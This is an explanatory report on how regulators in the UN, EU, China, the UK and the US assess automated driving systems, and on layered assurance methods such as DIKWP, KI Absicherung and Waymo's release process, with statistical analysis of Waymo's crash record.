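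GTR 26 became a global regulation with the June vote, but it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after countries received formal notice, which may explain the earlier date.

### What the UN rules require

Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on company processes, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The table matches the main requirements, as Sandhu and colleagues summarize them, to the five layers.

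| Requirement | What it involves | Layers it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Auditors examine how the company and its suppliers manage safety. | None directly, but it can cover how the company handles data and sets goals |
| Safety case | The company argues, with evidence, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. | Any layer about which the company makes a claim |
| Virtual, track and road tests | The ADS drives through normal situations, dangerous ones and failures. | Rules and decisions, and perception when real sensors are running |
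| Monitoring after release | The company reports collisions, emergency maneuvers, trips outside the operating limits and unauthorized modifications. | Mostly rules and decisions, with some of intent |
| No learning in the vehicle | The software cannot change its own driving behavior while in use. | Data and intent |
| Remote termination | Someone can shut down the ADS from afar, and it stays off until they authorize it again. | Intent |

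The audit of the safety management system covers how a company manages safety, which the five layers leave out. Under draft guidance from GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would verify that the company has a safety policy, a structure for governing safety and evidence of commitment to it. Uber's self-driving unit, which had no formal safety plan before the Tempe crash, would have failed this check.

Manufacturers have to show that the simulators they use for testing are credible. Proposals for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes, would have them describe test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, because none of these is enough alone. Assessors then run their own tests, which may take the vehicle outside its operating limits. If the ADS contributes to a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause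 and show that the problem has been dealt with before approval. This comes closest to requiring a diagnosis of which layer failed, although the manufacturer makes it.

The definitions also affect what a vehicle's perception system must detect. In May, the nonprofit Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The rules already list animal behaviors that an ADS may encounter, but some experts asked whether the wider definition would require cars to respond to insects. The group postponed the decision.

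After release, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has also studied warning signs such as short following distances. In recordings of ordinary drivers that included 1,402 crashes, following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A regulator could tell from a rise in close following that something is wrong, but not whether the car misjudges distances or accepts too much risk.

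The rules are still changing. In September, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). The working group has until January 2029 to submit its final draft amendments (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

### The European Union's test for a hidden pedestrian

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that stay within a set area or on a set route, and automated valet parking. It addresses perception, traffic rules and decisions more explicitly than the UN rules do. An ADS must detect specified objects and events, obey the country's traffic rules, and recognize when fog, rain or darkness takes it outside its operating limits. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put its occupants' lives ahead of others'.

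Some of the requirements are numerical. When another vehicle cuts in, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the difference in speed, is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is braking of 6 meters per second squared, $\rho$ is a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. At a difference of 5 meters per second, the EU limit is 0.67 seconds, or a gap of 3.3 meters. The limit applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. The reference driver in UN Regulation 157 needed about 9 meters at the same difference in speed. The two rules measure from different moments, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the EU limit is clearly based on faster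 reactions than a human's.

When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the ADS must cut its speed by at least 20 km/h (12 mph) before any impact. The woman behind the van is 12 meters ahead of the car. If a fault in data, perception or decisions delays braking by an extra half second, the car slows only from 20 mph to about 14 mph before hitting her. If a fault in rules or intent has the car traveling at 30 mph, it slows only to about 23 mph. The car fails the test in both cases, and the result doesn't show which of the five layers was at fault.

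A test track might not reproduce all five faults, because the stored speed limit would probably be correct there and no dispatcher would be telling the car to hurry. The result also depends on how far ahead the dummy appears, and the regulation does not specify that distance.

The authority must also conduct or witness tests with changing speed-limit signs, officers' orders to stop, and roadworks marked with cones, where these fall within the operating limits. Waymo's cars have failed in similar situations.

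The regulation would be less help with a crash like Cruise's. After a collision, an ADS must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. It cannot resume normal operation until its own checks, an operator or both confirm that this is safe. The regulation does not clearly forbid the movement that dragged the woman, because the Cruise car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition at the time.

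Until recently, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU under this scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible, but only for valet parking at no more than 30 km/h (19 mph).

### China, Britain and the United States

China's first mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on July 1, 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver can take over and perform a minimum-risk maneuver if the driver does not respond. These requirements concern the human user, whom the five layers do not cover, and the decision about when to stop. China's representative told the UN working party that the country's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds detail (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

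A draft amendment to China's traffic law would give manufacturers a stronger reason to check the rules layer. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for violations while the automated driving system is active, unless it could prove that the system was not the cause. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the draft, warns that carmakers could switch the system off or tamper with its data to avoid liability.

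The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally before the government can authorize it as self-driving. A company must also take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act therefore directly covers the rules layer, but leaves the detailed tests to later regulations. In 2025, the government announced that it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots before that.

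No federal agency in the United States approves how an ADS drives. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet general safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. The states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, which is how California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways.

The US voted for GTR 26 but would need domestic rulemaking to adopt it. NHTSA sought public comment on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to inform any such rulemaking. On July 31, 2026, the agency also began a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, which no federal rule would require companies to follow. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks, remote assistance and differences between local traffic laws.

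### How safe is safe enough?

| Rules | Safety level |
|---|---|
| UN | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk |
| EU | No more risk than manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations |
| China | Equivalent to a qualified and attentive human driver |
| UK | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, with better road safety overall |
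| US | No level to prove before sale, but a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk |

Suppose that human drivers on certain streets cause 10 injury crashes per 10 million miles, and that careful, competent ones cause 6. An ADS that causes 8 would meet the EU's basic comparison but fall short of the human standard in the UN, Chinese and British rules. This difference may be smaller in practice, because manufacturers in the EU must also consider data on careful driving when they set their targets.

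An assessor would have trouble finding the figure of 6 because nobody records how many miles careful drivers travel. Under UN guidance, a manufacturer can use a model of a reference driver, a list of good driving behaviors or both, and neither approach is presumed better (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). But these models differ. The UN's model driver in Regulation 157 waits more than a second before braking, while Waymo's is never distracted. An ADS could pass against one and fail against the other, so the assessor has to judge the model as well as the car.

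The ban on unreasonable risk covers dangers that may not show up in an average. A car that crashes less often than a careful human but sometimes drives into floodwater might satisfy the comparison and still pose an unreasonable risk. EU manufacturers have to compare risk both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

The EU regulation also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target, from road experience alone, would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, would need about five and a half years to reach that total.

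### Does approval turn the road into a laboratory?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that EU approval leaves much of the uncertainty about an ADS unresolved, and that testing continues in public. He starts from three reasons the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified for why outsiders may not understand an algorithm: companies keep it secret, most people lack the skills to read it, and machine learning does not follow human reasoning. He adds a fourth reason, that some behavior emerges only when a car operates in an open environment.

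In his account, regulators have responded by restricting where an ADS may drive, judging its overall behavior in scenarios instead of how its components work, and relying on road tests and monitoring after sale. He concludes that members of the public have become subjects in an experiment that continues after approval.

If a manufacturer departs from the standard scenario parameters, the regulation requires it to support its own safety measures with monitoring data that it can collect only once vehicles are in service.

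Eriksson's contrast between behavior and components applies less fully to hardware, because the authority must simulate faults in individual units and check the response. It also inspects the manufacturer's analysis of how parts could fail. But simulating a fault would not reveal that a detector misses half-hidden people because of bad labels, since no part has failed.

A defender of the regulation could reply that no laboratory can reproduce every street, that the limit of 1,500 vehicles restricts the public's exposure, and that delaying a safer system also causes deaths. The last point assumes that the system is safer, which the experiment is supposed to test. Medicines regulators also keep monitoring drugs after approval, but pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

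### What an auditor can learn about data and goals

Regulators avoid fixed component tests for several reasons. The EU regulation adds company documents to the tests because self-driving systems are complex, according to its preamble. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through company processes, including data management, partly to avoid separate test procedures for each product and a new approval for each model update. A fixed test of object lists also couldn't be applied to an end-to-end model that doesn't produce them. Japan wants the UN group to consider special requirements for end-to-end models because investigators may be unable to reproduce the models' errors or find the causes.

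An auditor can learn from documents how many half-hidden pedestrians are in a dataset, who labeled them and how many errors a second team found, but not whether both teams missed the same pedestrians. To find that out, the auditor needs to choose some recordings and have them labeled again.

The EU's list of required information includes sensors, maps, software architecture and test results, but not training data or labels. Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but the regulation does not specifically require expertise in machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers datasets, appeared two years after the regulation. Before granting approval, an authority could still ask for evidence such as the randomly chosen training examples that NHTSA requested from Tesla after a series of crashes.

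Written goals are easier to audit. A table of who may give the car which instructions takes a few minutes to read, and an auditor can put a reward function through the parked-car test. Neither the table nor the reward function shows which goals a trained network has learned. If the design lets a remote operator override the ADS, EU tests must include an override, so an authority could have the operator order the car to exceed the speed limit and check whether the car stays within it.

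Auditors also depend on the company's honesty, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging when they met with regulators. The EU regulation requires spot checks, which are most useful when the authority picks the recordings itself.

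## Where have layered checks been tried, and what did they show?

Regulators leave much of the choice of checks to companies, so the evidence on layered assurance comes mainly from trials that researchers and companies have run themselves. These trials covered very different systems:

| Trial | System | Who ran it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIKWP test | Maintenance records for 15 models of security equipment | Chinese university researchers | A ranking of the equipment and of invented maintenance bids |
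| KI Absicherung | A pedestrian detector | German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes | A method for assembling safety evidence |
| BMW's safety framework | A Level 3 system for traffic jams | BMW | The framework behind the system's release |
| Waymo's release process | Driverless taxis | Waymo, with outside audits of some procedures | A crash record covering 271 million miles |

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, has a more complete public safety case than any of these, but it has never been on a road. OASISS covers only datasets.

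### Data, information, knowledge, wisdom and purpose

DIKWP is the published scheme closest to the five layers. Its starting point is the knowledge pyramid, an older model in which people turn data into information, information into knowledge, and knowledge into wisdom. Hainan University's *Duan Yucong* (2023) describes how the computer scientist Yucong Duan and his team added purpose. On the street with the van, the five stages might look like this:

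- Data: laser returns and camera pixels.
- Information: a woman is standing beside a van 12 meters ahead.
- Knowledge: the limit is 20 mph, and people step out from behind vans.
- Wisdom: slow down before she moves.
- Purpose: finish the trip without hurting anyone, even if a dispatcher is in a hurry.

These correspond roughly to data, perception, rules, decisions and intent, although "knowledge" covers much more than traffic rules.

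In 2023, Duan also proposed a "white box" evaluation based on the five stages. A white-box test examines the steps that led to a system's final answer, whereas a black-box test judges only the answer. Mei and Duan (2024), in *Review of DIKWP application research for human-machine integration*, argue that the model can make AI decisions less opaque. A white-box test of a car would need access to the intermediate steps, which some end-to-end models do not provide.

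*Purpose-Driven Evaluation of Operation and Maintenance Efficiency and Safety Based on DIKWP* (2023) applied the scheme to maintenance records from a public-security information system. The researchers treated nouns and numbers in the records as data, and verbs and adjectives as information. To produce knowledge, they paired every item of data with every item of information:

$$K = D\times I=\{(d,i)\mid d\in D,\ i\in I\}.$$

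Combining ten items of each would give 100 pairs, many of them useless, so a classifier filtered the results using seven features. These included whether a device cost more than 100,000 yuan, connected to other equipment, or was out of warranty. Devices with six or seven features counted as core equipment, those with three to five as important, and the rest as general.

Two of the seven features are prices, so expensive devices tend to rank higher. The ranking classed both routers as general equipment, although a failed router can cut off everything connected to it. The paper does not compare the ranking with the harm that real breakdowns caused.

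The researchers invented three maintenance bids of 11, 12 and 13 million yuan for the purpose stage. They scored each by dividing the same benchmark cost by the bid and multiplying by a constant, so the lowest bid should always win. Yet the paper lists the 12-million bid as the best when the purpose is stability and the 13-million bid when it is quality. A reviewer who checked that stage separately could have found the mismatch by recalculating the three scores.

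No published study appears to have tested DIKWP on a vehicle or traffic system. Hainan University mentions uses in language teaching, data storage and smart-city management, among other fields. For cars, then, DIKWP is a way of sorting checks, and there is no evidence yet that sorting them this way prevents crashes.

*From Data to Wisdom* (Eduardo, 2026) cites two critics of the knowledge pyramid. Rowley (2007) found that writers define the pyramid's levels and the relations between them inconsistently. Frické (2009) objected to the idea that knowledge grows step by step out of uninterpreted data, because people choose what to observe based on what they already believe or want to know.

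The same is true of driving data. Labelers cannot mark pedestrians until someone decides whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as one. In the Tempe crash, an assumption about where people cross affected how Uber's software classified the victim. A layer's results can therefore depend on the layers above it as well as those below.

Eduardo treats the levels as functions that all influence one another. He also restores "understanding", a level in Russell Ackoff's influential 1989 version that later writers usually dropped. This level covers the critical appraisal of models, which is much of what safety engineers do.

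Separate tests are still useful when the boundaries between layers are blurred, but engineers who change one layer have to test the others again, including those earlier in the chain.

### Safety evidence from the car industry

KI Absicherung (German for "safeguarding AI") was a government-funded project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022, according to *KI-Absicherung*, the final report by the car-parts maker Valeo. Volkswagen led the consortium. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding an AI function's weaknesses, making them measurable and reducing them, using pedestrian detection as the example.

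Suppose a detector misses people when the sun is low. Engineers would first establish that low sun causes the misses, then measure the detection rate at each sun angle, change the training data and measure again. The safety case would include both sets of measurements and an argument that the remaining misses are acceptable.

Partners in the project supplied tools for different steps. The research institute fortiss worked on software that generates unusual inputs to find failures, and on ways to measure whether a test dataset is complete (*KI Absicherung*). Fraunhofer, a German research organization, suggests stating the conditions under which a detector is good enough, for example only for pedestrians taller than 50 centimeters. A person lying in the road may look shorter than that to a camera, so another part of the safety case has to cover them.

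The project mainly produced an agreed method. The German science news service idw reported that the partners would take the results to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800. The summary by Blank and colleagues gives no miss rates, so it does not show how much the method improved the detector. Research on the problem continues, and Feifel's 2025 doctoral thesis proposes new detection metrics as evidence for the safety of pedestrian detectors.

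Two related German projects dealt with other parts of the problem. KI Wissen worked on building existing knowledge, such as traffic rules, into AI models, and KI Data Tooling worked on producing and managing training data. Good results from each project would not show how the layers behave together in one car.

BMW's framework comes closer to that because the company used it to release a product. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in highway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). The paper's numerical examples trade some realism for clarity, so readers can learn the method but cannot recalculate the real system's risk.

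Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Assessment Method for AI-Powered Automated Driving Systems*, propose checks in three stages:

1. During design, the company derives safety requirements for the AI from those for the whole ADS. It then tests the AI component, the AI system, the ADS and the vehicle.
2. During evaluation, assessors combine simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit that covers the training data and the differences between the training environment and real roads.
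3. During operation, the company watches for abnormal outputs and trips outside the operating limits. It can respond by retraining the model, narrowing those limits or restricting the system's use.

Analysts diagnose failures roughly by layer, looking for the cause in the AI's architecture, its training data or faulty input from another part of the vehicle.

One step could weaken the method. If the AI's error rate is too high to meet a requirement, the developer may find the cause and then adjust the requirement. Suppose a detector must find 99% of pedestrians but finds only 97%. Lowering the target to 97% is acceptable only if something else, such as a lower speed, makes up for the additional misses. Chen and colleagues require the overall risk to stay acceptable, but they set no figure for it because AI is changing too quickly. They also report no trial of the method.

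### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) uses three layers. The architectural layer covers faults in the vehicle and its equipment, such as a sensor that stops working. The behavioral layer covers how the car drives, and the operational layer covers how the service is run, including remote staff. A failure in the behavioral layer could come from perception, rules or decisions.

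For each layer, Waymo defines hazards, criteria for accepting the risk, and indicators that show whether a release meets the criteria. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) notes that these values remain predictions until the cars are in service. Waymo (2025) announced a paper that sets out twelve acceptance criteria and explains who makes the decisions. The overall standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. One of the methods is testing against NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver.

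According to Waymo (2025), the German testing company TÜV SÜD spent several months auditing Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programs. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and watched remote assistants at work for several days. They concluded that the safety case program followed an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2, and that remote assistance followed industry practice.

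These audits are evidence that Waymo has sound procedures and follows them. They do not measure how often a remote assistant gives a wrong answer or establish whether the safety case is correct. Waymo announced the audits about two months before the remote assistant mistakenly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that an earlier review by TÜV SÜD used closed-course driving tests to confirm that Waymo's cars could recognize officers' instructions. That result is consistent with the later recall over hand signals if nothing on the test course blocked the cars' view of the officer.

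### How many miles would show a low death rate?

A long record on public roads might supply the evidence that audits cannot. Deaths are so rare, however, that even a perfect record takes a long time to become convincing. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ deaths per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda n}.$$

Take a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US average in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower, the chance of a clean record at the benchmark rate must be no more than 5%:

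$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet that is truly five times as safe as the benchmark has about a 45% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in its first 275 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just under the threshold. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, but Waymo regularly changes its software. The national death rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

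### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's figures through June 2026 cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human baseline comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the baseline to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported.

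| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are Poisson estimates from the rounded counts. The first is wide because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the baseline predicts. All the intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they don't account for possible errors in the baseline. If the baseline were not adjusted for unreported crashes, for example, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

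In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

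Teoh and colleagues found no Waymo deaths in those miles. At the rate in their data, human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. There were too few crashes involving cyclists for a firm comparison. Waymo had three, which is 19% more per mile than human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% fewer to 269% more. Waymo's own, larger count includes nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with the 65 expected from the baseline.

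The choice of baseline matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets its taxis serve, while the IIHS study covers the whole urban area. Even against the lower baseline, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but it is large with either baseline.

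Critics raise several other problems:

- Empty cars have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved one. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by about as much as injuries.
- The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on present-day traffic. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate but say that beating the average driver does not make a system safe.
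- The conditions are limited. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Waymo's baseline matches the location but not the time of day, because the mileage data do not record it.
- Outsiders cannot check other companies in the same way. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) highlights the patchwork of US crash data, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo because it publishes its mileage. Their result also depends on those mileage figures being correct.

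The replies about empty cars and average drivers are good answers to whether Waymo's service reduces injuries compared with ordinary traffic, but they do not show that the cars match a careful driver, which is the standard in the UN, Chinese and British rules.

### Why rule failures hardly affect the crash record

Waymo's cars can have a very low crash rate and still break the same rule repeatedly, because most violations do not cause a crash. None of the closed-lane incidents that Rivers reports caused a collision, so they would not appear in the crash totals, and the comparison excludes freeways anyway.

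Suppose one in 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus injures a child. A fleet that makes 100 such passes would then cause an average of 0.1 injuries. Waymo's total already includes about 180 injury crashes, most of them unrelated to buses, so nobody could detect the problem from the crash rate. Parents and regulators would still have good reason to consider the illegal passes unacceptable.

A faulty software release can also have little effect on the average crash rate. The release behind the school bus violations was in wide use for roughly 16 million miles. If a release doubled the injury crash rate over that distance, it would add about 11 injury crashes and raise the rate for all 271 million miles only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles.

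The comparison with human drivers leaves out some harm. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police data count human drivers' crashes the same way. If a robotaxi stops in a bad place and two other cars collide while avoiding it, that crash is left out, as is any delay to an ambulance behind the robotaxi.

The road record is good evidence that Waymo's release process, taken as a whole, has produced cars that injure fewer people on city streets, but it is poor evidence that the release criteria catch failures to follow traffic rules before release. The recalls suggest that the criteria sometimes miss them. Waymo says it evaluates every new configuration, so the August 2025 software presumably passed.

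The record also cannot show which layer caused the reduction. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the baseline, which could be because the cars saw other vehicles sooner, obeyed signals more consistently or approached more slowly. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the baseline. In the IIHS study, another vehicle struck Waymo's car in 13 of 15 such crashes between two vehicles, and Waymo's software has less control over being hit.

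Engineers could separate the causes by replacing one layer at a time with an older version and rerunning the same simulated conflicts. If crashes at intersections doubled with the old perception software but hardly changed with the old planner, the newer perception software would account for most of the improvement there. Several layers might also matter only in combination, and the 96% could not then be divided among them.
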